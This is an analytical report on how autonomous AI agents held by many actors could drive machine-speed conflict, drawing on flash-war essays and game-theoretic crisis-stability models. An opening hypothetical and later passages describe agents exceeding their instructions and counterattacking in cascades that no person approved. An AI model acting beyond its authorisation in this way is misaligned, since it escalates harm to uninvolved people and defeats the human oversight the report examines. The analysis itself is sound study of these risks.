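# Machine-speed conflict and crisis instability when many actors hold autonomous AI agents

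## The problem: fast agents in many hands

Machine-speed conflict is hostile action in which automated systems act and react too quickly for people to judge each step before the next. Military analysts have argued since the mid-2010s about whether it makes war more likely, focusing mostly on armed robots and cyberattacks. The question is now broader because many states, companies and groups run AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

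In a hypothetical case, an AI system guarding a power company's network detects an intruder copying files at one in the morning and traces the connection to servers in a neighbouring country. The company has authorised it to hit back, so it disables the servers. They belong to a shipping firm, whose own AI system classifies the outage as an attack and cuts every link to the first country, including one that a port there needs to run its cranes. The port's system alerts the navy's, which has standing orders for sabotage of ports and starts jamming the neighbour's coastal radar. By six o'clock, the two countries' defence ministers have woken to find the port closed, the radar jammed and a log of several thousand actions that no person individually approved. The original intruder may have been a criminal in a third country, but each minister now has to decide whether the other side is preparing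 an attack.

### Holders, agents and machine speed

An autonomous agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A holder is any state, company, group or person that can run capable autonomous agents under its own control. The power company, the shipping firm, the port and the navy are all holders.

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) classifies automated systems by the role they leave for a person. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless someone intervenes. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can monitor it and intervene in time. Scharre's example is a thermostat in an empty house. In this report, "autonomous agents" includes both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" systems.

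Machine speed is a pace of action and reaction too fast for a person to assess one step before the next comes. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, links the phrase to Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, and to the hope of deciding faster than an opponent. Speed and autonomy are separate properties, and Horowitz treats them that way in an earlier talk, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. For example, a thermostat is autonomous but slow, while a missile alarm may be very fast and still leave every decision to an officer.

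A supervisor who is formally on the loop is out of it in practice if the agent finishes its next ten actions before she has read about the first. Scharre defines damage potential as the harm a failing system can do before its operator corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. A faster system does more harm during the same delay, even if it fails no more often than a slow one.

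In late 2026, the best AI agents on public sale often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can work alone or in large teams. In cyber operations, they find flaws in widely used programs and write working attacks on them. They are far more capable than the systems Scharre described in a 2018 talk, Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). His example was Mayhem, a program that had won a Pentagon contest by patching holes in its own network and exploiting them in its rivals', and he put such systems at about the level of the top twenty human hackers. In military analysis, AI systems sort intelligence and suggest targets, while people still decide whether to strike. The main exception is defence against incoming fire. By 2015, at least 30 countries had guns or missiles for this purpose that could shoot without human approval if switched to automatic. Developers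 cannot yet guarantee that an agent will stay within its instructions. Models that anyone can download trail the best ones by months.

### The case for many holders, and the objection

A serious argument for wanting capable AI in many hands starts from the fear that one actor will use it to take control of everyone else. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count the concentration of AI capabilities among fewer and fewer actors as a danger in its own right, and include a permanent totalitarian regime among the worst outcomes AI could cause.

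Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders. The futurist Jamais Cascio points out in *High-Frequency Combat* (2015) that autonomous weapons would not refuse. If that check on power fails, one of the few left is other actors with comparable agents, who can resist, expose or outcompete anyone who tries to seize control. On this view, the danger is a monopoly on such agents, and a well-meaning government holding one is only somewhat better than a bad government holding it.

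The objection is that any holder strong enough to provide such a check on the others is also strong enough to start a conflict, on purpose or through a fault in its own systems. Strategists use the term crisis stability for the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking out of fear that the other is about to. If many fast agents undermine that condition, the arrangement that protects people from a single tyrant also exposes them to more frequent wars. Both arguments could be right, in which case the questions are how large each danger is and whether anything reduces the risk of war without bringing back the risk of tyranny.

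### From flash crash to flash war

The objectors fear what is popularly called a "flash war", a hypothetical conflict that automated systems start or widen before people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down by nearly a tenth within minutes.

An early use of "flash war" appears in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, published by Defense One in April 2015. Its author, Alexander Velez-Green, was a research intern at Scharre's think tank. His main example is a loop between two countries whose cyber defences counterattack automatically. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's systems, and A's defences respond in kind. The volume of attacks grows until it passes preset limits, which widens the retaliation to new networks.

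The essay also argues that alerting the operators early would solve only part of the problem, a point that later retellings tend to omit. Whichever country stops hacking back first leaves itself open to the other, so without trust or some means of enforcement, each has a reason to let its machines continue.

The comparison with trading caught on quickly. In August 2015 Cascio likened military AI to high-frequency trading and argued that it would make it inefficient or even dangerous for leaders to think through the consequences if their opponents did not pause. That November Scharre (2015), in *Disruptive Change in Warfare*, told a US Senate committee that militaries might want "human circuit breakers" even though they cause delay. A circuit breaker is generally a rule or device that halts automated activity when it crosses a preset limit. His report the following February explained where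 the comparison fails. Two states at war, unlike a stock exchange, have no regulator above them who can impose a halt, which makes the military problem worse.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the international relations scholar Frank Sauer extended the idea from the safety of single weapons to stability between states. They describe a severe political crisis in which two swarms of armed drones are deployed close together, and the control software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction could trigger a counterattack against an attack that never happened. The two sides could not test the encounter beforehand, because each swarm's behaviour depends on the other's software, and rivals do not share theirs.

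Scharre used the term "flash war" in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), where he called the prospect disastrous. But in the Carnegie Council talk that year, he said that flash wars between physical machines were "probably not that plausible", because vehicles and ships move slowly enough for people to begin to react. His concern was cyberspace, where exchanges take milliseconds.

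Altmann and Sauer disagree with Scharre. In their earlier essay, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, they argue that one swarm could wipe out the other within the flight time of a missile, which is seconds at close range. They seem to have the stronger argument about drones that close together, while Scharre seems to have the stronger one about fleets and armies. The common image of robot armies stumbling into battle is probably the least likely form of the danger.

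### Three claims under one name

The scene with the two swarms is persuasive partly because it combines three claims: the swarms must fire or be destroyed, a false signal sets them off, and each swarm's reactions then provoke more from the other. Any one of these could be true without the other two.

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use a capability now because an enemy may destroy it, or a patch or newer technology may make it useless, if its holder waits. Nothing has to malfunction. The holder may read the situation correctly and still conclude that striking today beats striking tomorrow. A drone swarm within reach of enemy missiles creates this pressure, and so does a cyberweapon that relies on a flaw the target could fix next week. (The phrase also has a looser use. The summary of a later interview that Luisa Rodriguez conducted with Scharre applies it to the competition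 that pushes armed forces to take people out of their decisions. That is a pressure to adopt machines, and a different matter from a pressure to attack.)

Accidental escalation requires a fault, but a single fault in one holder's system is enough. It can happen even if no one is afraid and the other side has no agents.

A cascade is a chain in which each automated reaction triggers further reactions, so that the total effect far exceeds the first disturbance. It takes at least two systems, all of which may be working exactly as their owners specified. The clearest small example, which Velez-Green and Altmann and Sauer both use, is from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon let software price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 1.27059 times its rival's, and the rival set its price at 0.9983 times the first one's. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.268, so each full round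 raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The real book reached about $23.6 million, without a single copy sold, before a seller stepped in.

The separation matters because the remedies differ. Forces that can survive a first strike reduce use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Better testing, and a person with the time and authority to say no, reduce accidents. None of these would have helped the booksellers, whose programs would have passed any test run on one of them alone. Stopping a cascade requires a limit somewhere in the chain, such as a circuit breaker, but that offers little protection against a government that has calmly concluded it should strike first. The relevant evidence differs too, since the 2010 crash is evidence about cascades but not about whether a general fears losing her missiles.

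### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Writers on flash war often call any unwanted escalation an accident. Strategic studies has more precise terms. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of how to manage escalation, also uses them.

Escalation is deliberate when an actor means to raise the level of conflict and knows that its action will do so. In February 1917 Germany resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, and its leaders understood that this would probably bring the United States into the war.

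Escalation is inadvertent when an actor intends an act but does not know that it crosses a line the other side has drawn. Suppose an army attacks a communications network to disrupt the enemy's tanks and aircraft, and the same network carries orders to the enemy's nuclear forces. The defender then sees the attacker's conventional strike as the start of a nuclear one. Horowitz, who is sceptical of several of the arguments that AI will cause nuclear war, accepts that such shared command networks are a complication.

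Accidental escalation comes from an act that no responsible person intended, such as a malfunction or an agent exceeding its instructions. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of a US Patriot air defence battery saw a false report of an incoming missile and brought the battery to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, and the shot killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. The error did not cause escalation because the victim was American, but the same shot at a neutral country's aircraft in a tense week could have.

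Autonomous agents make the last two categories hard to tell apart. The power company in the invented case authorised counterattacks but never meant to attack a shipping firm, so its agent's first move counts as accidental. The same move would have been inadvertent if the servers had really belonged to the thief and the neighbouring government had regarded any attack on its soil as an act of war.

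Truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to an analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies, and history offers few examples of wars that began without policymakers' authorisation. The analysis uses "inadvertent" more broadly than "unauthorised", to cover any war that leaders stumble into. This record is a reason to doubt warnings of accidental war, although it comes from a time when nearly every step of escalation required a person to act. The Dutch think tank HCSS observes that escalation easily reinforces itself, whatever set it off, because not losing becomes a goal in itself. A night of automated exchanges may be less likely to amount to a war than to leave two governments with damage to answer for, poor information and a deliberate choice to make by morning.

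## Crisis stability: when fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

The two defence ministers at the end of that night may both want peace and still have a reason to attack. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either man could fire in what he sincerely believes is self-defence.

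Strategists call it preemption when one side attacks because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. This can happen even when the sides have no quarrel beyond that fear. Schelling finds the same structure among business partners who could each run off with the joint assets, and among members of a criminal gang under police pressure, who may inform because they expect the others to kill them for informing.

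Schelling asked whether mutual suspicion could increase the temptation to strike first even when both players calculate correctly. In his first model, it does not. The story suggests that it would, because each side starts with a temptation too small to act on, and each round of "he thinks that we think that he will attack" makes it larger.

### The model with numbers

Two sides, A and B, each choose between holding back and attacking. If both hold back, there is peace and each gets 1. A side that attacks alone gets *h*, which Schelling sets at 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. If both attack at once, each gets 0. The first-strike advantage is how much better it is to attack first than to be attacked first, which here is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0. Even so, neither side has a basic reason to start a war, because peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack.

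Schelling then adds a probability *P* that a side attacks even though it should not, because its leader is irrational, its government secretly prefers war, or someone launches the attack by mistake. Each side has its own *P*, and both sides know both values. If a holder's autonomous agents are known to exceed their instructions sometimes, the chance that they launch an attack this way belongs in *P* too.

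Take *P* = 0.2 for each side, and suppose that both choose peace. The probability that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A attacks alone with probability 0.16, B attacks alone with probability 0.16, and both attack with probability 0.04. A's expected payoff is therefore 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 − 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.64. If A chooses to attack instead, B holds back with probability 0.8, and A's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so peace is the better choice for A. B's calculation is the same, and each side can work out the other's.

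With *P* = 0.8 for each side, choosing peace is worth 0.04, while attacking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Both attack, and both end up with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen otherwise.

Schelling also works out the uneven case. In the table, each payoff assumes that the other side has chosen peace.

| *P* for A | *P* for B | A: peace or attack | B: peace or attack | Result |
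| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 or 0.40 | 0.64 or 0.40 | Both hold back |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.14 or 0.10 | 0.46 or 0.40 | Both attack |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 or 0.10 | 0.04 or 0.10 | Both attack |

In the middle row, B would still prefer peace. But A, the more reliable side, has good reason to fear B, so it attacks. B can predict this and attacks too.

A direct comparison of A's two choices gives the dividing line. If A attacks, it gets *h* when B holds back and 0 when B attacks too, so its expected payoff is (1 − *P*)*h*, where *P* is B's probability. If A holds back, it gets 1 when B does the same and −*h* when B attacks, or (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Holding back is better when

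(1 − *P*) − *Ph* > (1 − *P*)*h*, which simplifies to *P* < 1 − *h*.

When *h* is 0.5, peace holds as long as the chance that the other side will attack for no good reason is no more than 50 per cent. This limit falls as surprise becomes more valuable, to 10 per cent at *h* = 0.9 and 1 per cent at *h* = 0.99. If a rival's agents had a 2 per cent chance of launching an attack by mistake during a crisis, that risk would not change the decision in the first two cases, but in the third it would be reason enough to attack first.

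### Fear that adds nothing, or everything

When both values of *P* are 0.2, the chance of war is 36 per cent. All of it comes from the blunders themselves, and each side's worry about the other's worry adds nothing. If B's *P* then rises while A's stays at 0.2, the expected payoffs fall steadily, to about 0.25 for A and 0.55 for B just below the limit of 0.5. Just above that limit, A attacks, B knows that A will, and both payoffs drop to 0. A does not become gradually more likely to attack as B's *P* approaches the limit.

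If B can see that A's fear of a blunder is too weak to make A attack, B has nothing further to fear from A, and A can see that too, so suspicion does not build. Schelling gets the same all-or-none result when the sides move in turn. The smaller of the two *P*s also does not affect the decision, so once B's *P* is over the limit, even perfect discipline on A's side does not prevent an attack.

If this is right, two rivals' behaviour would look the same at *P* = 0.05 and at *P* = 0.45, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that they are far from the limit.

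### The padlock

Schelling shows in a footnote that a side that fears attack can gain by losing the ability to launch a surprise attack. Let A's *P* be 0.2 and B's 0.6. Choosing peace is worth 0.12 to A and attacking is worth 0.20, so A attacks, B anticipates it, and both get 0. Now suppose that A cannot surprise B, so A gets nothing even if it alone attacks. Peace is then worth 0.08 to A and attacking is worth 0. A holds back, B knows it, and A ends up with 0.08 instead of 0.

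The same reasoning covers cases where a successful surprise would be better than peace. If an attacker achieves surprise only with probability *Q*, then *Qh* replaces *h*, and for two similar sides the condition becomes *P* < 1 − *Qh*. With *h* = 1.5, peace is impossible if surprise is certain, but at *Q* = 0.4 it holds as long as *P* is below 0.4. Each side therefore has reason to keep its own *Q* low and to let the other side see that it is low. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a private padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

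In practice, the value of surprise depends mostly on whether the victim can still hit back. Schelling's next chapter gives the example of Old West gunfights, in which either man could kill the other but only the faster one lived. If both were sure to survive long enough to return fire, neither would gain by drawing early. By this reasoning, 200 bombers safe from attack may be as useful as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. A weapon that can hurt people but not the enemy's forces gives its owner no reason to strike first.

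The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review adopted this idea as policy. It favoured putting a single warhead on each land-based missile to reduce either side's incentive to strike first (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). A missile with several warheads is a tempting target because one incoming warhead can destroy them all. Inspectors can count warheads, but it is much harder to see how the holder of a cyber agent could prove to a rival that the agent lacks some capability, and a limit that the rival cannot verify does not reassure it.

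### When fear does build gradually

The all-or-none result assumes that each side calculates and then decides, but Schelling points out that frightened people may not. If the householder's finger tightens on the trigger as he grows nervous, and the burglar notices and grows nervous too, the chance of a shot rises step by step, as it seemed to in the original story.

In the second half of the chapter, he describes a version of this in which nobody panics. Every warning system can fail in two ways. Its operators may take an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or take a seagull for an attacking plane and "retaliate" against a country that has not attacked. For a given budget, reducing one error generally increases the other. A government that comes to think an attack more likely will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its rival,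 now in greater danger of attack, usually lowers its own standard of evidence too.

Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side raises its false-alarm probability by half a percentage point for every point the other adds. An initial rise of one point on one side then grows to 1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.3 points. If each side adds 0.9 of a point instead, it grows to about 5.3 points. If each adds more than a full point, the probabilities keep rising until war breaks out.

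Both sides would be better off with less sensitive warning systems. In the fully symmetrical case, if they had to agree on identical systems, they would do best with none. But neither side can observe how much evidence the other will require in a future decision, so a promise to make a system less sensitive is hard to check.

Which of Schelling's two results applies depends on what people are deciding. In the reassuring result, a leader decides whether to attack, and fear adds no risk until it is strong enough to change the decision. But fear can raise the risk gradually if the leader is instead deciding how much evidence an automated system needs before it attacks. The second case fits holders of autonomous agents better because they decide in advance when their agents may act, so the first result is less reassuring here.

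### Stable crises with first-strike advantages

Schelling's model was apparently the first non-trivial application of game theory to international strategy to be published, according to O'Neill (1990), *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*. Few people built on it for years, and some of those who eventually did concluded that strategists had worried too much about the advantage of striking first.

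The usual argument about nuclear crises was that even a successful first strike would bring terrible retaliation, but a leader who thought war likely enough might still see striking first as the least bad option. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1989) studied games in which striking first brings an advantage but nobody ever does it. He identified four general conditions that together guarantee this outcome. In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his 1990 book, he writes that the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero in any game that meets these conditions.

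One of the assumptions is that there are only two nuclear superpowers. Another, as O'Neill notes, is complete information, which means that each side knows the other's options and what the other stands to gain or lose. A rough argument shows why these two matter. Suppose that a state will preempt only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to strike first. Two states with the same information cannot both think so, because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than one. At least one of them waits, and the other, knowing this, has nothing to preempt. (With more powers, the level of fear needed to justify a strike has to be higher for the result to hold.)

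Powell shows that his conditions are sufficient for stability but not that they are necessary, so a crisis that fails to meet one of them may or may not be dangerous. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two richer versions of a then-recent model of escalation and found that the solution could switch from no preemption to preemption depending on the structure of the game and the values they gave to the outcomes. Powell's result shows that a first-strike advantage is not enough by itself to make a crisis unstable. The result is less reassuring about AI agents because it assumes complete information, which is a poor description of what rivals know about each other's software.

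### Two slightly different views of the same crisis

Even a little uncertainty is enough to bring back the fear of attack. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that decide in every period whether to stay peaceful or attack. In the model, *V* is the value of lasting peace, *F* is the payoff from attacking first, *S* is the payoff from suffering a surprise attack, and *W* is the payoff when both attack at once. The paper separates two motives for war: the predatory motive, *F* − *V*, is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, and the preemptive motive, *W* − *S*, is the gain from attacking an opponent who is attacking anyway.

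If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, and know that the other knows, they can keep the peace whenever *F* is no greater than *V*. The preemptive motive plays no part. Chassang and Padró i Miquel then give each group its own reading of the value of peace, very accurate but not quite the same as the other's. For two equally armed groups, peace now survives only if

*V* > *F* + (*W* − *S*).

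The preemptive motive still matters when the readings are almost perfect. In Schelling's example, peace is worth 1, attacking first 0.5, mutual attack 0 and being attacked −0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which equals the value of peace, so the example is exactly at the boundary. In his own model, peace could survive any *h* below 1 if *P* was very small. With almost perfect readings, it needs an *h* below 0.5. The reason is roughly that a group whose reading falls right at the point of indifference cannot tell whether the other's reading is slightly above or below its own, so it has to treat an attack as an even chance. Putting *P* = 0.5 into Schelling's condition gives the same limit.

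In the model, more destructive weapons have two opposing effects. They make war worse for the attacker, which favours peace, but they also make it worse to be caught by surprise, which favours preemption. Suppose, using invented figures, that peace is worth 10. With light weapons, let *F* = 7, *W* = 4 and *S* = 2. The sum on the right is 9, and peace holds. With heavier weapons, let *F* = 6, *W* = 3 and *S* = −2. Attacking first is now less attractive, yet the sum rises to 11 and peace fails. With weapons that devastate everyone, say *F* = −50, *W* = −60 and *S* = −62, the sum is −48 and peace holds. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons helped to keep the Cold War from becoming open war, while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Cyber agents that can disable an opponent's networks but not destroy its cities look closer to the rifles,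 though that is a guess.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that when both sides have complete information, unequal strength is bad for peace because it tempts the stronger side to attack. When the two sides read the situation slightly differently, inequality can help, since the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one. But this works only if the weaker side keeps enough weapons to hurt an attacker, and they warn against reading the result as an argument for a complete monopoly of violence. The result is compatible with putting capable agents in many hands as a check on tyranny. The model supports giving every holder the means to hurt an attacker, but gives no particular support to making all holders equal.

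The possibility of misjudgment can similarly reverse the effect of peacekeeping. If both sides are fully informed, outsiders who arrive late make war more likely, because they shorten the long and painful conflict that both sides feared enough to be deterred. When the two sides may misjudge each other, the promise of late help can favour peace, because it makes a surprise attack less disastrous for the victim and so gives each side less reason to attack first.

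### Aggression without fear

Fear is the danger in all of these models. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, ask when aggression comes instead from a lack of fear. In their model, two players each hold part of a disputed territory, and each can challenge the other by moving forces in to claim more. If only one does so, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they fight. A lone challenger has a better chance of winning the fight, which between two equally strong players might be 70 per cent instead of 50. Neither player knows exactly how burdensome the other finds it to make a challenge.

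When a war would cause small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, one side's aggression makes aggression more attractive to the other, as in Schelling's burglar example (economists call this strategic complements). Otherwise, one side's aggression makes the other more inclined to give way (strategic substitutes). Each side then pushes because it expects the other to back down, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

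One result is that war can become more likely when it would be more harmful. If everyone dreads fighting, each side can demand more and expect to get it. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this explains many Cold War provocations, such as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's support for the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently because he believed Washington would accept it rather than risk a major war. This becomes dangerous when both sides push at once. In the late 1950s, China and India both moved troops into disputed mountain border areas. Neither could back down afterwards, and they went to war in 1962.

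The two kinds of conflict call for different remedies. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that a hawkish group can start a spiral of fear by sending alarming messages when the actions are complements, but not when they are substitutes. When they are substitutes, pacifists can prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down. Reassurance should help with a frightened rival, but it is less clear that it helps with a confident one.

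According to a footnote in the paper, the finding that fear matters only when war would do little harm depends on the assumption that a player who does not challenge can always avoid war by conceding. If players instead feared a surprise attack that led automatically to war, fear could again be the driving force when war would be very harmful and striking first gave a large advantage. The footnote is probably the better guide for agents that can disable a target before its owner has had time to concede.

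### How often fear has started wars

Preemptive wars appear to be rare, which suggests that the reciprocal fear of attack is not a major cause of war. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen" (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

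A later count, which looks very different at first sight, combines preemptive and preventive wars. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) estimated that 29 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were one or the other, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be worse off fighting later, even though no attack is imminent. Lindley put a war in the combined category when a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His data do not show how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate the two types.

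The counts are compatible, but only if most of Lindley's cases are preventive, since his best estimate corresponds to about 23 wars and three wars out of 79 would be about 4 per cent. States seem to attack fairly often because they worry about the future, but rarely because they expect an attack within days. This matters for AI because a holder whose advantage will disappear when its rival patches a flaw is closer to the preventive case than to the burglar.

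Reiter's result has a good theoretical explanation. Wars are costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. According to *Preemptive War*, a Game Theory 101 lecture page, a first-strike advantage causes war by itself only if it outweighs those costs, which it rarely does. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each 15. Each expects 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting, so both would accept any split that gives each at least 35. If whoever attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, each can expect 45 by attacking, so both would accept only splits that give each between 45 and 55. At 70 per cent, each can expect 55 by attacking, and no split of 100 gives both that much.

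The 60 per cent case shows a weakness in relying on Reiter's count. The first-strike advantage has not caused a war, but it has removed two thirds of the possible settlements, and a misjudgement about the rest could now lead to fighting. A historian would then blame the misjudgement, and the war would not be among Reiter's three. The argument from costs may also be weaker for software, because much of an attacker's cost in war is the loss of soldiers and equipment, and an attack by agents on a network puts neither directly at risk.

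Leaders may also stay out of the crises in which preemption would be most tempting. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models this for nuclear powers and finds that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. If so, preemptive wars are few partly because leaders fear such crises and avoid them. The cases to study would then include Israel and Egypt in 1967, along with crises in which both sides could have gained by striking first and neither did. Reiter counted wars, so his figure cannot show how many crises gave both sides a reason to strike first, or what fraction of those ended in an attack. It also gives the First World War the same weight as the Six-Day War.

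## What speed changes and what it does not

The payoffs in Schelling's one-shot game are the same whether the two sides have a week or a second to choose. Speed makes a crisis more dangerous only if it changes one of the quantities in the game, such as the value of surprise or the chance of a mistaken attack, or if it leaves people unable to stop what they have started.

### Deciding, arriving and finding out

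Warnings about machine speed are mostly about decision time, the time between receiving information and acting on it. The pace of a conflict also depends on how long a weapon takes to reach its target and how long each side takes to learn what happened and who did it.

AI shortens the time it takes to decide on an attack far more than the time the attack takes to arrive. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government takes 10 minutes to decide on a missile launch and the missile flies for 30. If a machine makes the decision in a tenth of a second, the total falls by a quarter, from 40 minutes to 30. Two drone swarms that start 500 metres apart and close the gap at 50 metres a second need 10 seconds to meet. If a commander takes 30 seconds to decide, letting a machine decide instead makes the attack about four times faster. If a cyberattack arrives in a tenth of a second, cutting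 the decision from 10 minutes to a tenth of a second makes the whole attack about 3,000 times faster.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz questions the fear that AI will let one state find and destroy another's mobile missile launchers, arguing that locating a launcher is not enough to destroy it. The location has to reach an aircraft or a missile battery, and the launcher may move before the weapon arrives. A disarming strike would have to hit launchers across a whole country at once.

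When the weapon's travel takes up most of an attack, a defender also gains little by deciding sooner than the weapon's arrival requires. A government whose forces can survive a strike loses almost nothing by using the whole flight time to check whether the attack is real. Cyber operations leave less time for such checks, although an attack that takes milliseconds may follow months of searching for a flaw and a way in. Agents that find flaws and write attacks shorten that search as well.

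Working out what happened and who did it is often the slowest part of responding, and faster decisions do the most harm when this part does not speed up too. A computer can log an intrusion immediately, but investigators may need weeks to trace it to a government. If two agents exchange one move a second and their owners need an hour to understand the first move, the agents will have made 3,600 more by then.

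### More moves, more chances of a mistake

Schelling also analysed a version of his game in which the sides take turns. Whoever has the turn can attack or wait, and on each turn there is a small chance that a side attacks by mistake. Before it waits, a side has to consider every turn that its rival still has to come. If the risk is *p* per turn and the rival has *n* turns left, the total risk is

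1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001, this comes to 9.5 per cent over 100 turns and 39 per cent over 500. It passes 50 per cent, the limit for peace in the one-shot example, at 693. (Schelling carries that limit over. But a side that strikes on its own turn is sure of surprise, so with the same payoffs the exact limit is lower, at about 33 per cent if only the rival makes mistakes. That takes 406 turns.)

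Both sides can count the turns ahead, so if there are too many, whoever has the first turn attacks immediately, before anyone has made a mistake, rather than waiting until turn 693. At one move an hour, 693 moves take 29 days, more than twice as long as the Cuban missile crisis. At one move a second, they take less than 12 minutes.

Schelling then tries the opposite assumption, that the total risk is fixed for the whole crisis and spread over however many turns it contains. If the total is 20 per cent, the risk per turn is 2.2 per cent in a crisis of 10 turns and 0.02 per cent in a crisis of 1,000. The number of turns therefore makes no difference to the total risk each side faces. He suggests a third possibility in a footnote on false alarms, a risk per unit of time. In that case a faster crisis is safer, because it ends sooner.

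The table compares the three assumptions, using illustrative rates.

| Source of the risk | 100 moves in a day | 1,000 moves in a day | 1,000 moves in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 per cent per move | 10% | 63% | 63% |
| 20 per cent per crisis | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 per cent per hour | 21% | 21% | 1% |

Software agents probably combine all three. Many faults exist before a crisis starts. If an agent's instructions let it disable any server that sends hostile traffic, it will make a bad mistake the first time such a server belongs to a hospital, and repeating the same move a thousand times adds no new risk. A fault like this poses a nearly fixed risk per crisis. Sensors that mistake sunlight for a rocket flame pose something closer to a fixed risk per hour.

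But agents built on language models can respond differently to the same input, and in a conflict they rarely see the same input twice, because the opponent's agents keep changing the situation. Each new situation is another chance to fail. An opponent may also try to trick the agent, and at machine speed it can make many attempts. So the risk per move seems too important to leave out, though it should depend on the number of new situations, which probably grows more slowly than the number of moves.

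Even a small risk per move adds up. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of carrying a fault that any crisis would expose, and a further risk of 0.01 per cent on each move. The total risk is 16 per cent after 693 moves and passes 50 per cent after 5,878, which takes less than ten minutes at ten moves a second.

These totals include only the moves on which an agent could attack. If an agent needs permission to touch anyone else's network, reading 10,000 log entries does not give it 10,000 chances to start a war. An owner who accepts a delay before attacking can therefore sharply reduce the number of dangerous moves while the agent does the rest of its work at full speed.

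### Does speed force people out?

Many writers doubt that owners will be willing to wait for human approval in a fast conflict. They argue that waiting slows a side down and the slower side loses, so each side removes the approval step, even if both would prefer that neither did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) extends this argument to nuclear weapons. It argues that a race to develop AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which raises the prospect that governments will hand launch decisions to machines.

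The slower side is most likely to lose when deciding takes up most of the response time and the first few exchanges settle the outcome, as they might between two nearby swarms. In other conflicts, the slower side does not necessarily lose. For example, a company that can restore its systems from backups within an hour may lose very little by letting an attacker move first. Acting quickly on bad information can also be worse than waiting. In remarks summarised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

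Human approval may cause less of the delay than it seems to, at least at first. The main example in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) is the Maven Smart System, US military software that combines intelligence and helps to identify targets. Before 2026, units such as the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Twenty people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. The software saved time on collecting and matching data, and people still approved the strikes.

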